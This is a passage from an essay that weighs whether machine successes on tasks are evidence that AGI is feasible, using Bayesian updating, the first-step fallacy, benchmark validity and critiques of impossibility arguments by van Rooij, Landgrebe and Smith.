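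To see how much such discoveries could matter, let the unknown share of tasks that need no understanding be anything from 0 to 100 percent, with every value equally likely. The expected share is then 50 percent. Suppose researchers pick ten tasks at random and find that eight need no understanding and two do. A rule that goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the new expected share as

(8 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 75 percent.

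The average is not quite the right quantity for judging whether this is a large step towards AGI. If "nearly all" means more than 90 percent, the probability that nearly all tasks need no understanding was 10 percent beforehand and is about 9 percent afterwards, because the two exceptions count heavily against it. If all ten tasks had turned out to need no understanding, the probability would have risen to 69 percent.

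The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the two exceptions really need understanding or just haven't been done by mindless methods so far. If researchers leave them out as undecided, the record is eight out of eight, and the probability of a share above 90 percent becomes 61 percent. Chess would have been one of the undecided tasks for decades. But leaving out all undecided tasks can also mislead, because a list that records only successes will look perfect whatever the true share is.

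The usual reply is that the tasks machines master first are not a random sample, because researchers choose problems they think they can solve and publish the solutions that work. Suppose researchers tackle 100 tasks strictly in order, starting with the easiest for mindless methods, and that the number of tasks that need no understanding is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The first ten tasks will be mindless successes whether ten tasks need no understanding or all 100 do. These successes therefore rule out only numbers below ten, and the expected number rises from 50 to 55. If the ten tasks had been chosen at random, it would have risen to about 92. Under the strict ordering, early successes change the estimate very little, but a longer run changes it more. After 80 mindless successes in a row, the expected number is 90.

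Nobody knows in advance which tasks will be easy for machines. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) discusses the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that it is comparatively easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, and very hard to make them match a one-year-old at perception and movement. People judge difficulty poorly because they are hardly aware of what their minds do best. Mitchell listed making sense of what we see, walking down a crowded sidewalk and carrying on a conversation among the things that people do without much thought but that had turned out hardest for machines. Within four years, judges in a Turing test were choosing a language model over real people as the human. So the fact that a task is still hard for machines is not very good evidence that it needs understanding.

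A fairer sample would consist of tasks that people chose before knowing how machines would do on them. Hardly any benchmark meets this condition. *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, is a test of questions that people find easy, but Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that some model had already got wrong, which biases the sample against machines.

A thousand narrow programs don't make one general machine unless something can recognise which program a new problem needs. To match people, the machine would also have to learn tasks that no programmer had prepared it for. Somebody might find a way to do that without understanding, but success on the thousand tasks wouldn't show that such a way exists.

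### The tree and the moon

Early work on machine translation shows how extrapolating from first successes can go wrong. By 1954 a mechanical dictionary could look up the words of a text one by one. Over the next ten years, Dreyfus reports, five US government agencies spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation research. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who reviewed the field, doubted that fully automatic, high-quality translation was a reasonable aim. Bar-Hillel (1959) gave the example of a boy called Little John, who finds the toy box he was looking for: "The box was in the pen." A translator has to realise that "pen" means a playpen here, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen, and no dictionary entry for "pen" can determine which meaning is intended.

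In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), Bar-Hillel explained why so many of his colleagues had thought a working system was close. They had solved many problems quickly and hadn't realised that these were "just the simplest ones". People now call this error the first-step fallacy, which means treating an early success as the start of a continuous path to the goal without evidence that the path continues.

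Dreyfus found the same pattern across AI. The most striking case was Herbert Gelernter's program for proving elementary theorems in geometry. In 1960 Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but this did not happen. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman opened an anthology by placing existing programs at the low end of a continuum of intelligence, and saw no reason to suppose that machines would never reach the human level. Dreyfus replied with a parody in which an alchemist, after a few transformations of baser metals, sees no reason why he should never find the philosopher's stone. He also described a man "hypnotized by the moon" who is inching up the last branches of a tree and resents anybody who tells him to come down.

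His brother Stuart later improved on the comparison. Mitchell quotes his remark that such claims were like saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. She lists the reasoning behind these claims as the first of four fallacies about AI, and gives more recent examples. People called Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution, IBM called its Watson system a first step into a new era of computing, and a headline called the language model GPT-3 a step toward general intelligence.

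As evidence that trees lead to the moon, the monkey's climb has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because it was almost certain to happen either way. A first step can still be evidence, though. If some route to AGI requires a machine that can hold a conversation, building one rules out one way that route could have failed. But this is strong evidence only if the machine would probably not have worked had the route led nowhere. Feigenbaum and Feldman offered no reason to believe that, and neither does a company that calls its latest product a step towards AGI.

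Comparing AI research to climbing a tree to reach the moon is less pessimistic than people often think, since the moon is reachable. Dreyfus pointed out in 1965 that people had turned lead into gold and touched the moon, but only by methods other than alchemy and tree climbing. The fallacy is therefore about whether known methods can produce AGI, and gives no reason to think AGI is physically impossible. Some later successes in AI also came from new methods. Language models proved a famous conjecture in number theory 63 years after Gelernter's deadline, and Mitchell credits the later advances in translation to deep neural networks rather than bigger dictionaries.

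Dreyfus made the opposite mistake himself. From a few years of slow progress he concluded that intelligent activities were discontinuous and that "the boundary is near", and he placed chess beyond it. Interpreting a failure takes as much care as interpreting a success. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) discusses a 2017 competition in which researchers submitted 160 statistical models to predict how the lives of teenagers had turned out, using a survey of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for school grades was 0.19. This would show that life outcomes are unpredictable only if the score could not be improved with more families, more information about them or a different sort of model. Dreyfus needed to rule out similar explanations for the slow progress he saw, such as the small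 computers of his day, but did not do so.

### When results carry over to other tasks

Whether a path continues is partly a question about induction. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, starts from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In the puzzle, every emerald examined before a certain date is green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if first examined before that date and blue otherwise. These emeralds are both green and grue, so they fit both the prediction that the first emerald examined after that date will be green and the prediction that it will be blue. Choosing between the predictions requires something besides the observations.

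AI benchmarks pose a less artificial version of the same problem. Suppose a model does well in law, mathematics, programming and spatial puzzles. It may have general ability, or it may only be good at short, self-contained questions in familiar formats. Both descriptions fit its test results, but only the first gives reason to expect that it could do a month of work in a real law office. Success in a fifth subject with the same format wouldn't show which description is right, because both predict it. Reynolds concludes that evaluators need evidence for the rule they are extending, "not a larger domain count". They can get it by changing the feature they suspect the model's success depends on, such as the format or length of the task, or by testing the model on the kind of task they want to predict.

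Reynolds's main point is that two sound results may not combine into a third. He imagines a model that answers 90 percent of legal questions correctly when it is given the relevant texts, and lawyers who catch 99 percent of the invented citations in drafts written by a product built on such a model. These results do not show that the checked drafts are nearly always right, because the product has to find its own texts and might overlook a decisive case one time in five without inventing anything. Both percentages would still be correct, but a fifth of the final documents would be seriously defective. Two findings can be chained together only if the system, cases, conditions, outcome and period at the end of the first match those at the start of the second, or if somebody tests the difference.

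Something close to this has happened. Companies advertised legal research tools as free of invented material because the tools drew on a trusted database. Magesh and colleagues, whom Reynolds cites, tested two leading tools and found invented material in more than 17 percent of answers.

Extrapolation can still work well under these requirements. For years researchers measured progress in computer vision by ImageNet, a benchmark in which a program assigns photographs to 1,000 categories. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how another team rebuilt it with new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models did about 11 to 14 percent worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Rankings also carried over to quite different collections of images, though scores often dropped sharply. ImageNet was therefore good evidence that one method was better than another, but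 poor evidence of how well either would do on other images.

AGI in the performance sense requires a certain level of ability, but a ranking of models only shows which are better than others. If each new model beats the last on every benchmark, that is a good reason to expect it to be better at most other things too, but it doesn't show how far any model is from doing nearly everything people can do.

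### The claim that AGI is already here

If somebody has built AGI, it is obviously feasible. The *Nature* comment of February 2026, by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argues that this has happened. Its title asks whether AI already has human-level intelligence and adds that the evidence is clear. According to Erika Johnson, who described the work for the University of California, they assess a "cascade" of evidence with three tiers:

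1. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. The expert tier requires gold medals at olympiads, problem solving at PhD level in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They held that the leading models had reached the Turing-test and expert tiers, and that few people ever reach the superhuman tier. The Riemann proof, nine months later, is at least a candidate for that tier. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their argument that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates." They ask that machines be judged the same way.

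The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied in a comment on the Daily Nous article that treating people and computers differently needn't be bias. He can usually tell at a glance whether something in a grocery store is real fruit, but a glance would no longer be enough if he knew that a lot of people had been working hard to make convincing imitations. Similarly, when a person without a phone answers a hard question, we know that a human brain produced the answer, probably in much the way our own would. We don't know this about a computer built by a large team of engineers.

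Maudlin is right that the same answers can be weaker evidence when a machine gives them. A person has few ways of passing a PhD-level exam without understanding the subject, but a model trained on a large part of what people have published may have many. If the questions are new and the solutions are long, however, the model also has few easy ways to pass, and Maudlin's reason for treating it differently is much weaker.

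Maudlin goes further and says that no output alone could show that a machine is intelligent, because a large enough lookup table could produce the same output. He considers it irrelevant that the table wouldn't fit in the visible universe. That is fair if the question is what "intelligence" means, as it was for Block. But Maudlin also says we infer intelligence as the best explanation of behaviour and should use all the available information, and the size of the universe is part of that information. He adds that language models prove an unintelligent system with generally good outputs can be much smaller than the table. That assumes language models are unintelligent, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

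The comment isn't quite consistent about what it is meant to prove. It informally defines AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. On that definition, someone who has watched a system do those tasks has nothing left to infer, so Maudlin's objection doesn't apply. But the comment also refers to inferring understanding from behaviour, which treats behaviour as a sign of something else and is therefore open to the objection.

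Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed a problem with the definition. The comment dismisses the demand that AGI should have a body as an anthropocentric bias, and gives the example of aliens who communicate only by radio. Story answers that the definition was already anthropocentric, since it refers to the tasks that humans can do, and some of those involve moving about in the world. Such an alien could be very intelligent without being AGI by the comment's own definition. Similarly, Olympiad medals and success on PhD problems show very high ability at tasks done on paper, but those tasks are not a representative sample of almost everything people do with their minds.

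*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the comment, objects to treating intelligence as "one sort of thing". It calls human-level intelligence a grab bag of related abilities, so the answer to the question in the title may be yes in one sense and no in another. If that is right, a list of successes shows that machines have the abilities on the list. Whether it is evidence of anything more depends on whether machines with some of these abilities tend to have the others.

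### Whether many successes add up

Chen and his colleagues are right that weak evidence can accumulate. A pass on the loose test had a likelihood ratio of 1.27. Ten independent passes would multiply the odds by about 11 (1.27¹⁰) and raise a probability of 50 percent to 92 percent. This calculation would be roughly correct if the passes came from ten unrelated teams, each with its own chance of finding a general method.

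A single system that passes all ten tests is a different case, because it either has a general method or it doesn't. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a system without one uses a separate mindless routine for each test, and that each routine passes half the time independently of the others. Its chance of passing all ten is then 1 in 1,024. Together the ten loose tests are as good as one very strict test, so the ratio is 3.97 and the probability of feasibility rises to 80 percent. But if every mindless pass depends on the same trick, such as having seen all the answers in training, a system that passes one test by the trick will also pass the other nine. The ratio then stays at 1.27, and ten successes are no stronger evidence than one.

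The number of tests a model passes matters less than whether it would need a different shortcut to pass each one without understanding. High scores on ten old public benchmarks may all come from having the test answers in the training data. If a model solves an open problem in mathematics, works out an unfamiliar game and repairs unpublished software, its success is harder to attribute to shortcuts, because one that helps with any of these tasks is unlikely to help with the others.

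Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and this correlation is what they originally meant by general intelligence. A single weighted combination of test scores typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the differences between people. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same correlation in the scores of 39 language models, released from 2019 to 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Among the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, one combination accounted for 90 percent of the differences.

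Part of that is progress, since later models are better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77 percent. Ilić and Gignac earlier found 66 percent in a much larger sample of 591 models. These figures are still higher than the human ones, so a model's score on one benchmark is usually a good guide to its score on another.

They don't show why the pattern holds. The models may share a general ability, or they may have learned from similar text, and developers also train them with the well-known benchmarks in mind. The pattern may not be stable either. On a group of four benchmarks, the single combination accounted for 92 percent of the differences among models from the year to March 2024, but only 64 percent among those from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length appeared. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models are becoming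 more specialised beneath their general ability, but he acknowledges that the later group, with only four models, is far too small to establish this.

Strong correlations also make it more reasonable to expect a model that has passed nine tests to pass a tenth, which makes the tenth pass less informative. Someone who uses the correlations to predict new successes can't then count each of those successes as fresh evidence.

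Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, suggests a better use for a large set of results. Psychologists understand "reasoning" through a network of expected relations rather than a single test. They expect someone who reasons well to be good at continuing sequences, drawing logical conclusions and planning, and to tend to have a good working memory. Anyone who says that a model reasons should therefore set out such a network first and then check whether the model's results fit it. Scores that fit a network stated in advance are much better evidence of an ability than the same scores put together afterwards, because there were many more ways for them not to fit.

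The relations that hold in people don't always hold in machines. Jung and colleagues, whom Reynolds discusses, gave language models psychological questionnaires designed for people. The answers correlated with one another much as the theory predicted. But when they ranked the models by their answers, the ranking didn't match how the models behaved in comparable practical tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings were reversed. So several tests can agree with one another and still all mismeasure the same thing.

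One system with many abilities can also combine them, which a collection of narrow programs can't do. A model might read a contract, notice that a payment formula is wrong, write a program to recalculate the payments and explain the error to the client. Separate successes in law, mathematics, programming and writing don't guarantee that it can do this, since each might come from a routine that works only when the question clearly belongs to one subject. Reynolds lists such interactions between domains among the things that separate tests don't settle. If the model can also handle combinations that nobody had in mind when training it, it becomes much less plausible that it has one narrow routine per subject. A sceptic would then have to suppose that a further routine chooses among the others and combines their results, even for problems its designers never saw.

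## Whether AGI needs understanding, and arguments that it cannot be built

It would be odd to call a system mindless if it could pick the right routine for problems its designers never saw and combine the results sensibly. But someone who defines AGI by performance doesn't have to decide whether the system is mindless. On that definition, each task a machine does without understanding is part of AGI already achieved, and premise 3 looks false.

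### Acting successfully without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi holds that AI separates successful action from intelligence. One of his examples is the dishwasher. Engineers built a box with racks and jets of hot water, in which a very simple machine can clean plates, instead of a robot that scrubs them at the sink. Floridi calls this enveloping, and he thinks people increasingly adapt the rest of the world in the same way, so that machines without intelligence can work in it.

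If Floridi is right, such machines could go on taking over tasks for a long time. Yet in a 2016 essay he called "true AI" logically possible but utterly implausible. His account also gives a reason to doubt that success at separate tasks will lead to AGI, because somebody has to design an envelope for each task, and that takes intelligence. The dishwasher, for example, can't clear the table or notice a cracked cup.

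Most definitions of AGI that laboratories and researchers now use are about performance. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues set the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. They would test each faculty with tasks that developers can't train on, and report what share of a representative sample of adults with a secondary education the machine outperforms. They deliberately ignore how the machine does the tasks. They would also test whole systems, including their tools, and they admit that this is like judging a person more intelligent for picking up a calculator.

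Learning is one of the framework's ten faculties, so completing a long list of tasks isn't enough even here. This requirement dates from when the term "AGI" became popular. Burnell and colleagues quote the book that took the term as its title, which required systems to be able to learn to solve problems that were unknown to them when they were created. The book also required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding", which the new framework turns into a measurable ability to monitor one's own thinking.

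Writers can easily slip from one sense of AGI to the other. An essay in the online publication The Hinternet argued that AGI is impossible, but its author later conceded that the essay may have used the term in both senses, because it started from a definition of AGI as the ability to perform any intellectual task a human can. The author also objects, fairly, that people who use such definitions tend to picture the work of educated office workers, which is a small part of what humans can do.

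### Whether generality itself needs understanding

A list of tasks leaves out much of what people do with their minds. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chess player who can also work out why an opponent has angrily left the room, and later use the incident in a novel. Nobody would think to list that. Even if somebody listed 1,000 kinds of task and built a routine for each, there would be 499,500 ways to combine two of them and about 166 million ways to combine three.

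This suggests an argument that AGI needs understanding even if only performance matters:

1. Open-ended work keeps producing tasks that nobody prepared for.
2. A system without understanding can do only the tasks that somebody prepared it for.

Therefore no system without understanding can do open-ended work.

The second premise is the doubtful one. It is nearly true by definition if "understanding" means whatever grasp of a task lets a system handle new cases. But a system might also handle new cases by storing so many patterns that some combination nearly always fits. *Shared Minds* (Tremblay, 2026), a review of research on human and machine cognition, argues that the difference is less sharp than people assume, since both seem to rely on statistics, association and approximation. Two similar processes may still differ in what they can achieve, but the similarity puts the burden of proof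 on anyone who claims that one of them must achieve less.

If the argument is sound, a mindless success is not a piece of AGI, and the domino search contributes nothing to it however many boards it solves. But if only understanding can produce success at open-ended work, then a machine that succeeds at such work understands something. A sceptic who uses the argument therefore can't also say that the machine might have succeeded mindlessly.

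A company's records of how much data, human labour and special software its system needed to do each new kind of work acceptably would be useful evidence here. If the hundredth kind needs as much as the tenth, people are still building a separate envelope for each one. If the amount needed falls towards zero, something from the earlier kinds of work is carrying over to the new ones.

Performance on whole jobs is another source of evidence. A system with a separate routine for each of ten steps, each 95 percent reliable, would finish about 60 percent of jobs without a mistake (0.95¹⁰). It should do worse if its routines don't fit together, while a system that keeps track of what the job is for should do better because it can notice and repair a bad step. Burnell and colleagues themselves say that testing faculties is no substitute for testing a system on the actual work.

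A machine would refute the second premise if it did open-ended work well but researchers who looked inside it found only narrow rules, with nothing that keeps track of what the work is about. Researchers have not found such a machine, but they have not inspected any current model thoroughly enough to rule out that it is one.

### Odds of zero

Some people argue that AGI is impossible, or at least impossible by present methods, regardless of what machines have done so far. Someone certain of this can ignore every success, because multiplying odds of zero by any likelihood ratio still gives zero.

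Evidence can still matter to someone who is less than certain that AGI is impossible. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that an argument for impossibility is sound, and would give AGI a 50 percent chance of being feasible if it isn't. They then give AGI a half percent chance overall. A success that is 100 times as likely if AGI is feasible as if it isn't would raise that to about a third.

A valid proof that AGI cannot be built could justify certainty. No observation would refute it, though observations could show that the proof doesn't apply to the machines people are building. Anyone with a weaker argument should be able to name a success that would count against it. If they would explain away every possible success, they have assumed that success is irrelevant without showing it.

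### A proof about learning from people

van Rooij and colleagues offer a proof. They accept that the mind may be a kind of computation, and deny that anyone can build a human-like one by training a machine on human behaviour. To show this they imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia can draw examples that pair a situation with something a person might do in it, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. The examples contain no errors, and Dr. Ingenia may use any method of learning, including those that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, such that

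Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, n is the length of its description, B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of those a person might show in s. The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If half of all behaviours are acceptable and n is 100, a success rate of 50.01 percent could be enough. Dr. Ingenia's probability of finding such a program may be just as small as this margin.

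Van Rooij and colleagues claim that Dr. Ingenia's problem is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the size of the input. At a billion steps a second, n³ steps take a thousandth of a second when n is 100, while 2ⁿ steps take about 40 trillion years. Van Rooij and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Hardly any computer scientists expect a fast method for NP-complete problems to exist, though nobody has proved that one can't.

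The proof works by contradiction:

1. It starts from a puzzle that Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be intractable. The solver can draw strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and knows that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to say which.
2. Suppose somebody had a fast learner for Dr. Ingenia's problem.
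3. The solver could give it the puzzle's strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", and it would return a program.
4. The solver could test that program on fresh strings, repeat the whole procedure many times, and keep the best program.
5. If the best program beats guessing, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, none does.
6. All these steps are fast, so the learner would make the puzzle tractable. Since the puzzle is intractable, there is no such learner.

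The puzzle is harder than it sounds. The two cases are far apart, but a short rule can produce labels that look random to anyone who doesn't know the rule, as a good cipher does.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that whatever companies build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", a system that looks human-like until somebody tests it properly. They extend this to single capacities such as language or reasoning, which they regard as already open-ended. They also reject building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could quickly build the pieces and quickly put them together, that would be a fast way to build the whole, and the theorem says there isn't one. So if the theorem applies, it defeats the idea that each task done is a piece of AGI done.

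In June 2026 two members of the team, van Rooij and Guest, repeated the claim to psychologists. They write in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that companies "won't even be able to get close".

### Where the people went

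Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof uses no facts about people. In step 3, the solver gives the learner strings and labels that may have nothing to do with human behaviour. A learner that works on human behaviour might fail on those, and then the contradiction disappears. The two claims are easy to confuse:

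- **What the proof shows:** for every fast learner, there is some collection of examples that defeats it.
- **What the conclusion needs:** examples of human behaviour defeat every fast learner.

Computer scientists have known for decades that some rules are too hard to learn from examples. But human behaviour is highly structured, as when a person's chess moves obey the rules of chess. NP-hard problems often have easy special cases, and Guerzhoy compares the intractability proof to calling a specific logic puzzle intractable because that type of puzzle is intractable in general.

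He also shows that, by the same reasoning, learning to classify the labelled photographs of ImageNet should be intractable, although researchers trained a network to do it in 2012. The mathematics does not change when those photographs replace "human behaviour".

van Rooij and Guest don't answer him, but a footnote of theirs suggests a reply. They allow that a system may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks", and a fixed set of smallish photographs might be one, whereas the theorem concerns what happens as situations grow. This doesn't help with another of Guerzhoy's examples, telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. That remains easy however large the picture is, and the substitution works just as well there.

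Guerzhoy mentions one defence, that the proof allows only collections of examples that a computer can generate quickly. He answers that this still allows gibberish no person would produce and labels made with a cipher.

Repairing the proof would first require a precise definition of "human-like", since nobody can prove a theorem about an undefined collection of examples. It isn't obvious that AGI has to be human-like. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) consider human intelligence and human psychology separately in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* A machine that never lost its temper or forgot a name would not behave much like people, but it could still do all their intellectual work.

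A repaired proof would also have to account for the assumptions built into learners. No learner is best on every possible problem, but each favours certain patterns and does well where they are common. For example, the networks that first succeeded on ImageNet have a design that suits natural images. Guerzhoy grants that people may never find the right assumptions for AGI, and claims only that nobody has proved they won't.

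He considers one more way to repair the argument. People can follow almost any procedure with pencil and paper, including one for encrypting a message, so some human behaviour can't be learned from examples. If a person encrypts messages with a secret random key, no machine could learn to predict the results without the key. But no other person could either, so the failure wouldn't be evidence that the machine lacks general intelligence.

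So the theorem doesn't make success irrelevant, and the rest of the case for "decoys" has to be judged on evidence. Van Rooij and colleagues say that present systems miss even the very low standard in the formula and are wrong in exponentially many situations. The second claim is weaker than it sounds, because there are about 10³⁰ situations of length 100, and a machine that got 99 percent right would still be wrong in about 10²⁸. And a random string of characters is almost never something a person would say, so any model that can hold a conversation does far better than chance in the conversations people have tried.

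They also write that if you think your AI is very human-like, you aren't testing it critically enough. This is sensible advice to experimenters, but if it were a rule for interpreting every result, no success could ever count against their argument. A better prediction from the theorem is that machines trained with a realistic amount of computation should perform closer to chance as situations become longer and more complicated. If their performance holds up, human behaviour is probably one of the easier cases.

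### A gamble that grows on average and ruins its players

Landgrebe and Smith call AGI impossible for a different reason, which doesn't depend on computing time. According to Simon's (2023) discussion of their book, they argue that AGI would be possible only if somebody could adequately model certain complex systems as a whole, either the brain or the world it has to deal with, and that nobody can.

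A complex system, in their sense, changes its own workings over time, is never at rest and behaves differently in different contexts. All organisms are complex systems, and in their view so is all of inanimate nature. In their October 2026 restatement, they rely mainly on one property of such systems, non-ergodicity. A process is non-ergodic if the average from following one case for a long time can differ from the average across many cases at once.

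They illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. A player who starts a round with $100 ends it with either $150 or $60, so the expected amount is $105, a gain of 5 percent. But a player who wins one round and loses the next goes from $100 to $150 to $90, a loss of about 5 percent a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. After 100 rounds the expected amount is about $13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players account for the high average.

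Machine learning depends on similar averages. Training reduces a model's average error on a sample of past cases, which guarantees good results on later cases only if they come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing cases that don't, so no sample of it can be adequate.

The gamble illustrates the definition well, but it doesn't support the conclusion. It is non-ergodic, yet two numbers model it completely. It even becomes ergodic if one records the logarithm of the money, because each round then adds one of two fixed amounts. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is simpler than real complex systems, but it shows that non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a system impossible to model. They need a further reason why brains and societies can't be modelled. The lack of a guarantee isn't enough, because a method can work without one, and people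 have no guarantee that the future will resemble their past experience either.

They do have good answers to two common arguments that AGI can be built. The first relies on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. They reply that the theorem shows only that such a network exists, not that training would find it. The second is that brains obey physical laws, so a computer could simulate one. They don't dispute that a computer could do this given the equations and the starting state of some 10²⁶ particles, but they deny that anybody could supply these.

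### Whether AGI needs a perfect model

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied to the book, and most of his objections apply to the restatement too. He distinguishes simulating a system's behaviour, which means giving the same outputs for the same inputs by any method, from emulating it, which also requires going through the same steps. Landgrebe and Smith wrote in the book that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. Rapaport thinks simulation is enough for AGI, and that the machine need not copy any particular person. People differ a good deal in ability, and the machine only has to get within their range.

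He also doubts that the model has to be so accurate. Engineers built steam engines without a complete mathematical account of them. Human drivers cope with traffic, which is complex, using a rough and partial idea of what is going on, though they sometimes crash. Following the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, Rapaport argues that thinking has to leave most things out, because anyone who attended to everything could not act.

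Landgrebe and Smith now add that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to function, since even a partial disturbance such as intoxication impairs the brain. But the brain's dependence on its own parts doesn't show that a different device would need the same ones. Van Rooij and Guest, also critics of AGI, give the example of digital and mechanical clocks, which tell the same time by different means.

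They also say that an exact simulation of one brain still wouldn't be a predictive model of an open environment, because it would reproduce only one course of events. But no person has such a model either, so here they seem to ask more of a machine than of the people it has to match.

Rapaport also distinguishes two senses of "impossible". Modelling such systems is epistemically impossible if nobody now knows how to do it, and logically impossible if no future mathematics could do it. He objects that the book claims logical impossibility but mostly gives evidence for the epistemic kind, with phrases such as "any existing form of mathematics". Otherwise it relies on the opinions of eminent physicists. It offers nothing like Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rapaport compares the argument to saying that the only way to the moon is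 a ladder and that no ladder is long enough. He thought the chatbots of 2023 only appeared to understand, and he expected AGI to need other methods as well.

### Successes that Landgrebe and Smith said would not happen

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail tests that evaluators continually renew from changing, real-world processes, keep out of training and prevent developers from optimising for, because machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". By their own account, success on such tests would therefore count against their view. They also admit that flawed benchmarks are no evidence that AGI is impossible.

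Read literally, the prediction has already failed. Almost every long conversation is a sequence of words that nobody has produced before, and language models handle such conversations routinely. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came a month after the restatement, wasn't in anyone's training data either. Landgrebe and Smith could reasonably answer that mathematics follows explicit rules and is therefore not a complex system in their sense. That would reconcile their thesis with the proof, but they can't say the same about conversation, which they have always treated as something machines clearly can't do.

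In their book, first published a few months before ChatGPT was released, they said that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. Rapaport remarked the following year that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, though he agreed that it didn't understand. They also call mastery of language necessary and sufficient for AGI, so they have to maintain that current models have not mastered it. A five-minute Turing test is too short to show that the models have.

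A longer trial would be fairer to both sides. A system could do an ordinary job for a year in a workplace where the customers, rules and colleagues keep changing, without its developers retraining it for each change. If it did about as well as a competent new employee, Landgrebe and Smith would have to accept either that machines can cope with such an environment or that their thesis predicts nothing. If its work got steadily worse over the year while employees adapted, that would be better evidence for their view than any they now have.
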